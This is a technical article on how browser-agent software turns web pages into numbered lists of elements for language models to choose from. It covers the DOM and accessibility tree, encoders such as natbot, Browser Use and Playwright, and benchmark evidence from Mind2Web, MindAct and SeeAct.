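# Presenting a Web Page to a Language Model as a List of Options, and Where This Fails on Arbitrary Sites

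## Web pages, page elements and the agent's task

A browser agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on websites for a user, such as booking a hotel room or changing a delivery address. The model chooses what to click and type, but it cannot operate a browser itself, so other software has to turn the current page into something the model can read and turn the model's reply into a click or a keystroke. This software commonly goes through the page's structure, numbers each link, button and text field, and has the model choose a number. It then performs the action and repeats the process with the updated page.

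The method depends on how well a page's structure describes the controls a person would see on the screen. Web standards only partly ensure that the structure describes them well, because of how a browser represents a page.

### From HTML to the DOM

A website sends its pages as HTML, a text format in which tags mark out the parts of a document. An opening tag, its closing tag and whatever stands between them make up an element: a heading, say, or a link. Elements nest inside one another, and an opening tag can carry attributes, which are pairs of a name and a value. Here is a small field from an imaginary hotel form, where the user enters the size of the party:

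```html
<div class="row">
  <label for="guests">Guests</label>
  <input id="guests" type="number" value="2">
</div>
```

The `div` is a plain container used only for layout. The `for` attribute ties the label to the input box with the matching `id`.

The browser parses this text into a tree that it holds in memory, the Document Object Model or DOM. That is the account in the HTML standard of WHATWG, the standards group that Apple, Mozilla and Opera set up. Leaving out the line breaks and spaces, which get nodes of their own, the field looks like this as a DOM:

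```
div    class="row"
├─ label   for="guests"
│  └─ text   "Guests"
└─ input   id="guests"  type="number"  value="2"
```

The HTML file and the DOM hold the same information until scripts start to change the page. Every element in the DOM is an object that scripts in the page can read, alter or delete, and scripts can also add new elements. MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)*, a reference page for web developers, gives an example in which one button adds a box to the page and another removes it. Neither change affects the HTML file that the server sent. Commercial sites routinely change the DOM in this way. For example, the suggestions under a search box may not exist in the DOM until someone starts typing.

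An agent therefore gains little from downloading the HTML. It has to read the DOM in a running browser after the scripts have run, and read it again after every action, because any list of a page's elements describes the page only at the moment it was read.

### The accessibility tree

Blind users often browse with a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of a page aloud. Browsers build a second tree for such software, the accessibility tree. Bay, in *Full accessibility tree in Chrome DevTools*, describes it as a simplified derivative of the DOM, without the nodes that carry no meaning. Each remaining node has a role, such as button or heading, and usually a name. Bay's worked example is a form that asks for the user's age. The Guests field has the same build, so in Chrome's tree it comes out roughly as follows:

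```
labelText
  staticText   name="Guests"
spinButton     name="Guests"  value="2"  focusable  editable
```

A spin button is a box for numbers that the user can step up or down. The container has gone (Chrome keeps many such leftovers in its internal copy of the tree, but does not pass most of them on to screen readers). More usefully, the word "Guests" now belongs to the field itself. In the HTML a reader has to follow `for` to `id` to find out what the box is for. Here one line is enough, and the line gets shorter still in the text format that Playwright's *Snapshot testing* sets out, with the role first, then the name in quotation marks, then any value:

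```
- spinbutton "Guests": "2"
```

*Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a draft from W3C, the main standards body for the web, defines how the browser computes the name. The browser tries several sources in order and generally stops at the first that yields any text. It starts with `aria-labelledby`, an attribute that points to other elements whose text serves as the label, and then tries `aria-label`, a name written directly in the tag. Next it tries HTML's own labeling features, such as the `label` element or an image's alternative text, then the text inside the element, where the role allows it, and finally the tooltip. The name "Guests" comes from the `label` element. An icon button with none of these sources has a role but no name.

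Attributes that begin with `aria-` belong to ARIA, a vocabulary developers use to describe an element's role, name or state to assistive software. Developers need it because they invent controls faster than HTML adds elements for them. W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.3* (2026) gives the example of a collapsible tree menu. HTML has no element for one, so developers build it from containers and scripts. The result looks and behaves like a tree menu on screen, but a screen reader may find only the containers. A `role` attribute can identify it as a tree, and other attributes can indicate that a branch is open or a box is checked. The same draft recommends using a native HTML element wherever one exists.

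ARIA changes what the browser reports about an element but not what the element does. A container with the role "button" does nothing when clicked unless a script handles the click, and a container that works as a button may lack the role. The accuracy of the accessibility tree therefore depends largely on how carefully the developer wrote the page.

The accessibility tree also differs from what a sighted person sees. Chromium's developer document *How Chrome Accessibility Works* lists several ways the tree departs from the DOM. Style rules can insert text that has no DOM node, such as the numbers of a list. The attribute `aria-hidden` can remove a whole sidebar from the tree while it stays visible on the screen. The tree also keeps some elements that a sighted person can't see, because W3C's rules for names don't count an element as hidden when it is fully transparent, off the screen or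 behind another element.

This tree is useful to an agent mostly because it is short. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the example of a text field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of HTML and two lines of accessibility tree. Vardanyan founded a company that makes a browser agent, and one form field can't establish how much shorter the tree is for an average page. The example does show that the extra length comes from nested containers, styling classes and decoration, very little of which helps an agent decide what to type.

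### The model and the browser controls

A large language model takes in text, and in many current models images as well, and produces new text one token at a time. A token is typically a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once. HTML uses up tokens quickly. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) cites pages of 40,000 to 500,000 tokens in WorkArena, a set of test tasks in workplace software. Early models could not take in pages of that length, but some recent ones have windows of a million tokens. The observation for a step is whatever the software puts into the model's prompt about the current page, whether HTML, an accessibility tree, a screenshot or a list of numbered elements.

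A program can read a page's internals and control the browser through Chrome's low-level interface, the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP). Chrome's own developer tools fetch the accessibility tree over CDP, as Bay explains. Chrome runs a document embedded from another site in a separate process, so the tools must request each such document's tree separately and combine the trees.

Playwright is a browser automation library that spares programmers most of this work. It offers commands such as "click this element" or "fill this field with that text" and carries them out in a real browser. In the agents that Enomoto and colleagues tested, the model might write `fill('12', 'hello')`, and Playwright would enter "hello" into the element with identifier 12.

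### One step of the task

With these parts in place, the task at each step is easy to state. The agent has a goal in ordinary words, an observation of the current page and a record of its earlier actions. It must produce the next action. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *MIND2WEB*, write an action as a pair of a target element and an operation, and allow three operations: click, type and select an option from a menu. Typing and selecting also need a value. If *e* stands for the element, *o* for the operation and *v* for the value, the action at step *t* is

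a<sub>t</sub> = (e<sub>t</sub>, o<sub>t</sub>, v<sub>t</sub>)

with *v* empty for a click. Suppose the goal is a room in Lisbon for four people. At some point the right action is the Guests field, type, "4".

To give that answer, the model has to work out that the number of guests needs changing and, separately, match that intention to the right element on the page. The second ability is called grounding. The model can write its answer in several ways, which differ in how much it has to come up with itself.

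It could write a selector, a short expression that picks out an element by its attributes or its place in the tree. For the Guests field `#guests` would do. On an unfamiliar site, however, the model may not know what the developer called the field, and a reasonable guess such as `#guest-count` matches nothing. It could also give a position on the screen in pixels, which it would have to estimate from a screenshot. Or the software could put a numbered list in the prompt:

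```
[5] textbox "Destination"
[6] spinbutton "Guests" value 2
[7] button "Search"
```

The model now answers `type 6 "4"`, and the software looks up which DOM element the number 6 stands for. The list of numbered elements is the option list, and each number is an element's index. Experiments in driving a browser with a language model go back at least to a 2021 demonstration with GPT-3 and to natbot, a 2022 program, and the approach is still in use. Playwright MCP, a package that offers Playwright's commands to language models as tools, gives every node in the accessibility tree a short code such as `e5`, which is valid only until the page changes. The model uses the code to specify which element to click or type into.

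*Snapshots*, Playwright's documentation for that feature, calls such references exact and contrasts them with the guesswork of coordinates. Playwright is making the case for its own design, but it is right that each reference identifies a single element. Index 6, for example, leads only to the Guests field. The list doesn't prevent the model from choosing 6 when it should have chosen something else.

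Models can also invent an index. Enomoto and colleagues counted actions that named an element missing from the page, and found that one of the weaker models made many more of these errors when it read full HTML instead of the shorter accessibility tree. An invented index does little harm because the software can check it against the list and reject it before anything happens, whereas a misjudged pixel position will often land on another control and activate it. The drawback of the list is that the model can act only on elements the software found and included.

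### Mind2Web

Much of the early evidence on this method comes from Mind2Web, a dataset that Deng and colleagues at Ohio State University published in 2023. Earlier test sets mostly used simplified pages or a few sites. Mind2Web has 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites popular in the United States, covering travel, shopping, services, entertainment and information. The average page has over a thousand elements, and the average task takes 7.3 actions.

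Paid workers proposed the tasks. The researchers asked them for goals, such as finding out tomorrow's weather in New York, rather than instructions about which fields to fill in. The workers then demonstrated each task in a browser with a recording tool built on Playwright. When a worker clicked an element, the tool held back the click until the worker had chosen which operation to perform, then carried it out. The tool also saved the pages, including their HTML, the DOM with its layout, and the network traffic. The researchers checked every recording, discarded 61 of the 2,411, and reworded the descriptions of 390 more.

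These pages are real, but they were recorded under favourable conditions. Before the recording began, workers closed pop-up windows and cleared CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out. The researchers also chose only sites that their tool could access without trouble. Most of the sites are in English.

To find out how well an agent copes with sites it has no training examples for, Deng and colleagues split the tasks four ways:

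| Part of the dataset | Tasks | What the agent has met in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,009 | – |
| Cross-task test | 252 | Other tasks on the same sites |
| Cross-website test | 177 | Other sites of the same general kind |
| Cross-domain test | 912 | Nothing from the fields of information and services |

Element accuracy is the share of steps at which the agent picks an acceptable element. More than one element can be acceptable, because a button often contains a separate text element and clicking either has the same effect. The scoring program finds the nearest clickable element around the recorded one and also accepts the visible elements within that element's bounds. Step success also requires the right operation and, if the operation takes a value, the right value. Task success requires every step to succeed. The researchers average the step measures within each task and then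 across tasks, so a task of fourteen steps counts the same as a task of three.

Mind2Web scores each step separately and supplies the correct earlier steps. At step five, the model receives the recorded page and the human worker's first four actions, even if its own answers to steps two and three were wrong. On a live site, an agent has to continue from the results of its own actions. One wrong click can leave it on a page where the remaining steps make no sense, and Mind2Web does not test whether it could recover.

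Task success is still a strict measure. If an agent got each step right nine times in ten, and its errors were independent, it would get every step of a seven-step task right only 48% of the time (0.9<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.48). Some steps scored as errors would be correct on a live site. A shopper can set the price filter before or after choosing a size, but the recording contains only one order, so the other is scored as a failure. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest trials on live websites, with people helping to judge the results.

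## Turning page elements into numbered options

The program that builds the option list is called an encoder, and there is no standard for how it should work. Encoders differ in what they count as a control and in how much of the surrounding page they keep, so two encoders can give a model quite different options for the same page.

### From the DOM to a list

An encoder first reads the page's current state from the browser. In its 0.x versions, Browser Use, an open-source browser agent, simultaneously requested the DOM, the accessibility tree, and a snapshot with each element's position and style from Chrome. It then matched the results by the internal number Chrome gives every node, so that one record held an element's tag, role, name and rectangle on the page.

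The encoder must then identify the elements a user could operate. Tags identify the obvious ones, such as links, buttons, input boxes and menus. The HTML standard classifies elements like these as "interactive content", and Cypress, a tool for testing websites, starts from that category and adds a few rules. A `role` attribute with a value such as `checkbox` can also indicate that a user could operate an element, as can a click handler, a function in the page's scripts that runs when someone clicks the element.

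Handlers are harder to find than tags. Some appear in the HTML as an `onclick` attribute, but a script can also attach one after the page has loaded, without leaving a trace in the HTML. The encoder then has to query the browser or look for indirect signs. A change to the browser tool agent-browser, *feat: add cursor-interactive element detection in snapshots*, checks for `onclick`, a pointer cursor, and `tabindex`, an attribute that can make an element reachable with the Tab key.

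Visibility is a separate test, because pages are full of closed menus and unopened dialogs. Browser Use rejected an element if its style hid it or made it fully transparent, if it had no rectangle, or if the rectangle lay outside the viewport, the part of the page now on the screen. An element can pass all of these tests and still be covered by another, which takes a further test to detect. Some tools let the model choose how much to see. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for a tool that lets Claude models operate a browser, describes three settings. The default returns every visible element, `interactive` returns only the visible controls, and `all` adds elements outside the viewport.

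Each remaining element needs a name the model can recognise. An encoder that reads the accessibility tree can read this name directly, while one that reads only the DOM has to build it from the labels and text the browser would use, or from the placeholder, the grey hint in an empty field. An icon button without a name appears only as "button", so the model has to guess its purpose from the neighbouring lines.

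Finally, the encoder assigns the element an index, writes its line, and stores the index and element as a pair in a map that the model never sees. According to Stagehand's *browser use*, Stagehand, another browser library, returns an accessibility tree for the model to read and a separate map from the tree's identifiers to XPaths, each of which is a path through the DOM to one element. Anthropic lets the application's developer decide what the map holds, which can be an accessibility-node number, a stored selector, or anything else that leads back to the element.

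### A flight-search page

Suppose the user wants a flight from Oslo to Lisbon on 14 March, and the agent has opened a page with this markup:

```html
<a href="/account">Sign in</a>
<label for="orig">From</label>
<input id="orig" type="text">
<input id="dest" type="text" aria-label="To"
       placeholder="City or airport">
<div class="date-box">Departure date</div>
<button>Search</button>
<script>
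  document.querySelector(".date-box")
    .addEventListener("click", openCalendar);
</script>
```

A person sees this as a link, three boxes and a button. The third box is a plain container that a style sheet makes look like a field, and the script at the end opens a calendar when someone clicks the box.

A simple encoder keeps an element if it has an interactive tag, an interactive role or an `onclick` attribute. The link, the two input boxes and the button pass. They get their names from three different places: the link and the button from their own text, the first box from its label, and the second from its `aria-label`. The model receives this list:

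```
[1] link "Sign in"
[2] textbox "From"
[3] textbox "To"
[4] button "Search"
```

Meanwhile the software stores the map, here with invented node numbers:

```
1 → node 118
2 → node 121
3 → node 122
4 → node 127
```

The model replies `type 2 "Oslo"`. The software splits the reply into its parts, checks that 2 is in the map, fetches node 121 and has the browser library fill it in. With a map called `options` that holds Playwright's handles to the elements, the executed command would be

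```python
options[2].fill("Oslo")
```

The next step fills in Lisbon the same way, and the list now shows both values:

```
[1] link "Sign in"
[2] textbox "From" value "Oslo"
[3] textbox "To" value "Lisbon"
[4] button "Search"
```

The date is still missing, and no valid reply can set it. The encoder left out the date picker because it has no interactive tag or role and its handler is not in an attribute. The encoder also left out the picker's text, because it prints only controls. Nothing in the list shows the model that the page offers a choice of date, so pressing Search looks like the sensible next step. The site might then return flights for today, or reject the form with a message that this encoder wouldn't print either.

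### Why typing is not a choice from a list

In the notation of Deng and colleagues, the first reply above is the triple (2, type, "Oslo"). The list restricts the element and the operation. There are four elements to choose from, and each allows only an operation or two. How much freedom remains depends on the value. If O(e) is the set of operations that element *e* allows, and V(e, o) is the set of values that operation *o* accepts there, the number of possible actions is

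|A| = Σ<sub>e</sub> Σ<sub>o ∈ O(e)</sub> |V(e, o)|

A click takes no value, so each element that can be clicked adds one possible action, which gives four on the flight page. A drop-down menu adds one action for each option in it. A text field accepts any string. Even if the text had to be exactly ten lower-case letters, each of the two fields would allow 26<sup>10</sup> values, or about 140 trillion.

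The model therefore picks the field but has to write the text. The goal often supplies the words, as it does here, but it doesn't specify whether the site requires "Lisbon" or the airport code LIS, or in what order to enter the day and month in a date field. The software can reject an index that isn't in the map, but it has no comparable check for a badly written value.

The commands in Playwright's *Interaction* contain the whole triple, as in `fill e3 "hello"` for a text field or `select e7 "United States"` for a menu. Anthropic's tool also has a command like this, which sets a form field's value directly. But its `type` command doesn't include an element and enters text wherever the cursor is, so the model first clicks the field by its reference, then types, then perhaps presses Enter. It can send all three commands in one turn. If one fails, the application is supposed to skip the rest,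 since otherwise the text could end up in the wrong field.

### natbot

The smallest complete program of this kind is probably natbot. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, posted a demonstration on 29 September 2022 in which GPT-3 operated Chrome, and Willison (2022), in *nat/natbot*, linked to the code the next day. The prompt contained the user's objective, the current address, a simplified version of the visible page, the previous command and a few worked examples. The model answered with one of five commands:

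| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `SCROLL UP` | Move up one screen |
| `SCROLL DOWN` | Move down one screen |
| `CLICK X` | Click element X |
| `TYPE X "TEXT"` | Type the text into element X |
| `TYPESUBMIT X "TEXT"` | Type the text, then press Enter |

LangChain, a library for building programs around language models, includes a version of natbot's encoder, and the whole of it fits in a single short file. It asks Chrome for a snapshot of the page, throws out tags such as `script` and `style`, and keeps whatever lies at least partly on the screen. Links, inputs and images keep their kind. Anything else that Chrome reports as clickable becomes a "button", and the rest is "text". There is no proper calculation of names. The encoder copies out five attributes (`type`, `placeholder`, `aria-label`, `title` and `alt`) and adds the text inside links and buttons. On the flight page, natbot's rules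 give roughly this:

```
<link id=0>Sign in</link>
<text id=1>From</text>
<input id=2 text/>
<input id=3 text To City or airport/>
<text id=4>Departure date</text>
<button id=5>Search</button>
```

The From field no longer has a name. Its label is now a separate line of text, and only the order of the lines suggests that the two belong together.

The date picker gets further here than it did with the simple encoder, because Chrome reports its container as clickable and natbot classes it as a button. But natbot then drops the container because it has neither a useful attribute nor text of its own. The words "Departure date" are a separate text node inside the container, and they remain as line 4. The prompt tells the model to click only links, buttons and inputs, so a model that follows it won't click line 4. `CLICK 4` would still work, because natbot puts every line in its map and clicks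 at the centre of the element's rectangle, which for these words lies inside the date picker.

This means natbot still clicks by coordinates, but the software calculates them, whereas a model that reads a screenshot has to estimate them. Before each click, natbot also removes an attribute that makes links open in new tabs, because it can follow only one tab.

Ordinary programming mistakes can also make an encoder fail. LangChain's version appears to have a bug in how it gathers the text inside a link or button. The code adds text to an element's list only if that list already contains something, and every list starts empty. Links would then appear without their words, and a button whose only name is its text, like Search, would be missing from the options. Neither fault would be apparent from the model's prompt.

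Posting as natfriedman (2022), Friedman called the program "quite flakey" and "just a toy", and wrote that the hardest part had been getting the DOM out of Chrome and into a form that GPT-3 could read in one prompt. The *natbot* repository listed "Better DOM serialization" among the improvements wanted, along with a better prompt and support for several tabs. One developer who had built something similar replied to Friedman that he had lost useful cues, such as class names, by simplifying the HTML. The same thing happens on the flight page, where natbot discards the class `date-box`, the clearest hint in the markup that the container had anything to do with dates.

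### Identifiers in later tools

Later encoders keep natbot's basic arrangement but select and describe elements more carefully. Browser Use's 0.x versions numbered only the elements they classified as interactive, and printed more attributes, including whether a box was checked or a menu was open. They also filtered out elements inside the rectangle of a link or button, so that an icon and a caption within one button did not become two extra options. On Browser Use's command line, `state` listed the clickable elements and `click 5` clicked the one numbered 5.

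BrowserGym, a framework that the software company ServiceNow built for testing web agents, gives every DOM element an identifier in an attribute called `bid` before reading the page. The same identifier then appears in both the HTML and the text of the accessibility tree, so `click('12')` works whichever one the model has read. To carry out the click, BrowserGym searches the page for the element whose `bid` is 12. The agents that Enomoto and colleagues tested wrote their actions in this form.

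The table shows how a Search button might appear in each system. The identifiers are only examples.

| System | Line in the observation | Reply that presses it | What gets an identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| natbot | `<button id=5>Search</button>` | `CLICK 5` | Every line, including plain text |
| Browser Use 0.x | `[5]<button>Search</button>` | `click 5` | Elements judged interactive |
| BrowserGym | `[12] button 'Search'` | `click('12')` | Every DOM element |
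| Playwright | `button "Search" [ref=e9]` | `click e9` | Every node the accessibility tree exposes |
| Anthropic | `button "Search" [ref_4]` | `left_click` on `ref_4` | Every element returned |

The last column matters for controls like the date picker. If an encoder numbers only interactive elements, the model can use a control only when the encoder recognises it. Playwright also gives references to headings, lists and other non-interactive nodes, so the model can try clicking the date picker's container if it remains in the tree, even though nothing marks it as a control. The observation is longer as a result, and most of its references are not useful.

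Browser Use has since moved away from the numbered list as its standard method. Version 1.0 came out on 10 November 2026, and *browser-use 1.0.8* (Zunic, 2026) describes an agent that writes short pieces of Python and runs them against the browser. Some numbering remains, since the sample code includes `bu.click(41)` and an "ultrafast" mode, the default with two of the company's models, acts on identifiers from the accessibility tree.

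The August 2026 version of Anthropic's tool accepts either a reference or a pair of coordinates for most mouse actions. The documentation recommends references where a page has a usable accessibility tree, because they still work when the layout shifts. It recommends coordinates for content that the tree doesn't describe. Reading the tree often takes fewer tokens than a screenshot, according to the documentation, which gives no figures. The numbered list was still in use in late 2026, but in both products it had become one of several ways to operate a page.

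### Flat lists and indented trees

The simple encoder's output is a flat list, with one control after another and nothing in between. That is enough for the flight-search form. Once the results arrive, a flat list of controls might look like this:

```
[8] button "Select"
[9] button "Select"
```

If the user asked for the cheaper flight, the model has nothing to go on. An indented tree keeps the text around each button and shows what belongs together:

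```
list "Flights"
  listitem
    text "07:10, 142 euros"
    [8] button "Select"
  listitem
    text "13:45, 96 euros"
    [9] button "Select"
```

The right answer is now clearly 9. Repeated names are common on real pages, wherever a list has the same control in every row. Playwright's sample to-do list has two checkboxes with the same name, and only the text beside each shows which task it ticks off. *Web Use*, a small open-source agent, handles this by printing headings, labels, table cells and containers such as forms and menus around its numbered controls.

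A flat list can keep some of this context if it includes plain text in page order, as natbot's does. The prices would then appear just above their buttons, and the model could infer the grouping. This works only if the list stays in page order. In *The Impact of Element Ordering on LM Agent Performance*, Chi, Talwalkar and Donahue (2024) measured the effect of shuffling it. They used VisualWebArena, a set of test websites with tasks that involve images, and gave the model a screenshot and a list of elements, first in DOM order and then shuffled. Success fell from 74% to 44% with GPT-4V and from 64% to 37% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, although the shuffled list still included every element with its name and index.

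The same experiment suggests which text an encoder can omit. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, removing the text of the controls cut success from 64% to 54%, and removing only the text outside them cut it to 57%. Removing both cut it to 35%, about as low as shuffling did. Removing the HTML tag mattered less for Gemini (61%), though GPT-4V lost 13 points. Chi and colleagues ran these trials on easy tasks that an earlier agent had already solved, so the percentages don't show how well such agents do in general. The models are also old. A current model may well be better at understanding a shuffled page, but the two "Select" buttons would be just as ambiguous without the prices.

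It is less clear whether indentation helps beyond order and text. In *Beyond Pixels*, Schiepanski and Piël (2025) tested GPT-4o on 52 page states from 18 web tasks, asking it which elements to act on. The model was right in 73% of cases with a shortened DOM that kept some nesting, and in 46% with the page flattened to running text and the controls left in place. The researchers conclude that HTML structure helps the model identify what is important. However, the flattened version also had its attribute filter set to the maximum, which removed most of the attributes, and many controls have their names in attributes. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 27-point gap is due to the lost nesting and how much to the lost attributes.

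### Numbered boxes on a screenshot

The software can also mark the options on a screenshot by drawing a box around each interactive element and printing the element's index beside it. The model replies with a number, which the software looks up in the same map as before. Researchers call this Set-of-Mark prompting. The model doesn't have to estimate pixel positions, and it can see layout, colours and product photos that a text list leaves out.

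Most agents that use numbered boxes send the text list along with the picture. When Chi and colleagues removed the text but kept the boxes, success fell from 74% to 39% with GPT-4V and from 64% to under 4% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. An earlier study of phone apps found that the boxes worked about as well without text. Chi and colleagues suspect that screen size explains the difference, since a desktop page shows far more at once than a phone.

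The opposite change, keeping the text and dropping the picture, has had mixed results. In the same tests, it brought GPT-4V down to 39% and Gemini to 46%. Schiepanski and Piël tried it with the numbered screenshots that Browser Use produced at the time, and success fell only from 67% to 62%, which could be chance in a sample of 52. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. VisualWebArena's tasks were designed to need images, whereas Schiepanski and Piël drew theirs from a general set of web tasks, where the words on a control usually indicate what it does.

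A numbered screenshot would help only a little with the flight page. The model could infer from a box reading "Departure date" that the page takes one. But the software numbers only the controls in the same list of detected controls, so the date picker would have no number and the model would have no valid way to select it. Playwright's *Vision Mode* handles a similar case, a gear icon missing from the accessibility snapshot, by having the model estimate the icon's position from a screenshot and click there. The click opens a settings panel whose fields have references, and the agent goes back to using those.

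## How the model picks one option

The model has to choose one entry from the list. A large page's list was too long for early models, so programmers split the decision into smaller ones. In June 2021, the developer Sharif Shameem (sharifshameem, 2021) gave GPT-3 control of Chrome and the objective "please buy me Airpods". Even a simplified DOM was far too long for one prompt, so his program split the page into chunks and gave GPT-3 each chunk in a separate prompt with the objective and the possible actions. GPT-3 proposed one action per chunk, then selected the best proposal in a further prompt, a process Shameem compared to a tournament bracket. Instead of training the model for the task, he only put a few worked examples in the prompt. The agent reached the product page but then got sidetracked by Walmart's privacy policy.

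Shameem wrote that on complex pages the time needed to produce an action grew only with the logarithm of the page's size. This can be true of the waiting time if the winners of each round go on to another round and all the prompts in a round run at once. The number of prompts, and so the cost, still grows in proportion to the page's size.

### Scoring, describing or choosing

Programs have used language models in three ways to identify an element. In the example of the results page, one "Select" button is beside a fare of 142 euros, the other is beside a fare of 96 euros, and the user wants the cheaper flight.

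The model can score each element separately. It takes the goal *g* and one element *e* as input and returns a number, s(g, e), for how well they fit. The software then picks the element with the highest number. Because the model processes one button at a time, it can't compare two fares to find that 96 euros is the lower one.

The model can also describe the target, for example as the "Select" button for the 13:45 flight, and let the software search the page for it. The model can compare the fares before it writes the description. The search may still fail, because two buttons match "Select" and the departure time is in a neighbouring element.

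Alternatively, the model can answer a multiple-choice question. The prompt lists all the options, and the model writes only the number *i* to which it gives the highest probability, P(i | g, e<sub>1</sub>, …, e<sub>n</sub>). Because this probability depends on all the options, the model can compare the fares.

### MindAct's rounds of five

MindAct is the agent that Deng and colleagues built and tested on Mind2Web. A small ranking model first reduces the page to 50 candidates, and a larger language model then chooses among them:

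1. The software divides the candidates into groups of five and adds the option "None" to each group.
2. The model answers one question per group, reading the five elements with some of the HTML around them.
3. If more than one element has won, the software forms new groups from the winners and the model chooses again.
4. The process ends when one element remains, or when the model has answered "None" for every group.

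Along with its choice, the model writes the operation and any text to enter.

If the model picks an element in every group, narrowing fifty candidates to one takes 13 calls in three rounds: ten for the fifty candidates, two for the ten winners, and one for the last two. Without the ranking stage, an average Mind2Web page of 1,135 elements would take 227 + 46 + 10 + 2 + 1 = 286 calls in five rounds. Each call removes at most four elements, because it takes in at most five and passes on one. Narrowing *n* elements to one therefore takes at least (n − 1)/4 calls but only about log<sub>5</sub> n rounds. A page with ten times as many elements needs about ten times as many calls and one or two more rounds.

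The answer "None" saves calls. If the model rejects all nine groups that lack the right element, the first ten calls settle the matter.

Deng and colleagues compared the three ways of choosing on new tasks from websites that the models had met in training:

| Method | Model | Element accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Score each element | DeBERTa-base, 86 million parameters | 26.8% |
| Generate the element | Flan-T5-base, 220 million parameters | 20.2% |
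| Multiple choice in groups of five | Flan-T5-base, 220 million parameters | 43.6% |

The last two rows share a base model, so the 23-point difference between them is good evidence for the multiple-choice format. The comparison with scoring is weaker evidence, because DeBERTa is a smaller model with a different design and also produced the shortlist from which Flan-T5 chose. DeBERTa ranked the right element in its top 50 at 88.9% of steps, but first at only 26.8%.

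### The trouble with "None"

With three worked examples in the prompt and no training on Mind2Web, GPT-3.5 picked the right element at only 20.3% of steps on the same multiple-choice questions. Deng and colleagues suggest this was partly because it often answered "None" on the grounds that the task could not be finished on the current page. They call this "somewhat accurate", because most tasks run over several pages, but the model only had to choose the next element to use. GPT-4 reached 41.6% in a smaller test with 50 tasks and ten candidates per step.

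Splitting the list makes it hard for a model to know when to answer "None", even if it understands the question. If 50 candidates are split into groups of five and only one element is correct, "None" is the right answer in nine of the ten first-round groups. Choosing "None" in the remaining group permanently eliminates the correct element. In each group, the model has to judge whether the best of five options is good enough without seeing the other 45.

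Some goals also suit a tournament better than others. The cheapest flight on the page is also the cheapest in its group, so it can win every round. But if the goal is to find the second-cheapest flight, that flight may be in the same first-round group as the cheapest and be eliminated.

### Is choosing easier than generating?

Deng and colleagues adopted multiple choice partly because of an argument in *Don't Generate, Discriminate* (Gu, Deng and Su, 2022). A plan that a computer will carry out must follow the rules of a formal language and refer only to things that exist. A model that writes the plan from scratch has to meet both requirements, even though its training may have covered neither the language nor the environment. Gu and colleagues propose that ordinary software explore the environment and list only plans that would run. The model then only has to judge which plan fits the request.

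Their system, Pangu, builds a plan in stages. The software lists every valid way to extend the best partial plans so far, the model scores the results, and the search stops when no extension scores higher than the plan it already has. With a model of the GPT type, the score of a candidate *c* for a request *u* is the probability of the candidate's text given the request:

P(c | u) = Π<sub>j</sub> p(c<sub>j</sub> | u, c<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>j−1</sub>)

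where c<sub>j</sub> is the candidate's *j*th token. A model that generates text uses the same probabilities to pick one token after another, but nothing then keeps it to plans that exist. Gu and colleagues tested Pangu on questions about Freebase, a database of 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. Even the small model BERT-base set new records on standard test sets. With ten labelled examples, the larger model Codex beat all earlier methods on one of them.

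Web agents make the kind of error Gu and colleagues had in mind. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) gives the example of a model asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, a used-car site. The model tried to type into a search field, but its selector matched nothing available on the page. One valid action was to click the "Shop" link in the header. The model probably produced a search field because one is a reasonable guess for a site that sells cars.

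The Mind2Web results support the argument only in part. Pangu scores its candidates separately, as DeBERTa did, and DeBERTa beat generation by 6.6 points despite being less than half the size of Flan-T5. Multiple choice beat DeBERTa by another 16.8 points. Some of that gain comes from combining two models, but some probably comes from letting the model compare options. This advantage is separate from that of having only valid options to evaluate.

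Software can also make sure the model picks a valid element by checking the index in its reply. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), a model that names an element missing from the page gets an error message and up to five more attempts. *Prune4Web* (2025) describes an agent that similarly treats any reply outside a fixed set of actions as invalid. These models also generate their answers, but they only need to write an index to name an element.

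### SeeAct: text options and marked screenshots

A model that can read images doesn't need the HTML to decide what to do next. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, had GPT-4V look at a screenshot and describe its next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. Their agent, SeeAct, then had to find the element that the description referred to. The researchers compared three ways of doing this, and also had people identify the element GPT-4V meant. These are the results for 30 Mind2Web tasks on websites from the training set, although GPT-4V itself had no training on the tasks:

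| How SeeAct found the element | Element accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4V gave the element's type and text, and software searched for them | 4.7% |
| GPT-4V chose a lettered box on the screenshot | 15.1% |
| GPT-4V chose from text options, up to 17 at a time | 48.9% |
| A person identified the element | 72.9% |

The 4.7% is mainly due to the software's search for the described element, so it isn't strong evidence that describing a target is harder than choosing one. The last row also starts from GPT-4V's descriptions, and a person using them found the right element at nearly three steps in four. Many elements have no text of their own, or have their text in a neighbouring element, and the software could not match these to their descriptions as a person can by looking at the page.

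The lettered boxes caused different problems. Zheng and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 predictions and found that in 53% of the errors, the description named the wrong action, compared with 26% without boxes. They attribute the difference to boxes covering important parts of the page. In another 21% of errors, the target had no box or label, so the right answer was "None", but GPT-4V made up a label. In 18%, it recognised both the element and the labels but matched them incorrectly. Small controls sit close together on web pages, so a letter at the corner of one box can easily seem to belong to the next.

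These are weaknesses of a 2023 model that had only the picture to choose from. Sending the text list as well adds a small complication. The prompt in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) has to include a warning that some elements in the accessibility tree may not appear in the screenshot.

With text options, SeeAct still scored 24 points lower than when a person identified the elements. Some of this gap comes from the ranking stage, because a person could choose any element on the page, while GPT-4V could choose only from the ranker's 50 candidates. On live websites, SeeAct completed 26% of 50 tasks with text options, compared with 50% when a person identified the elements.

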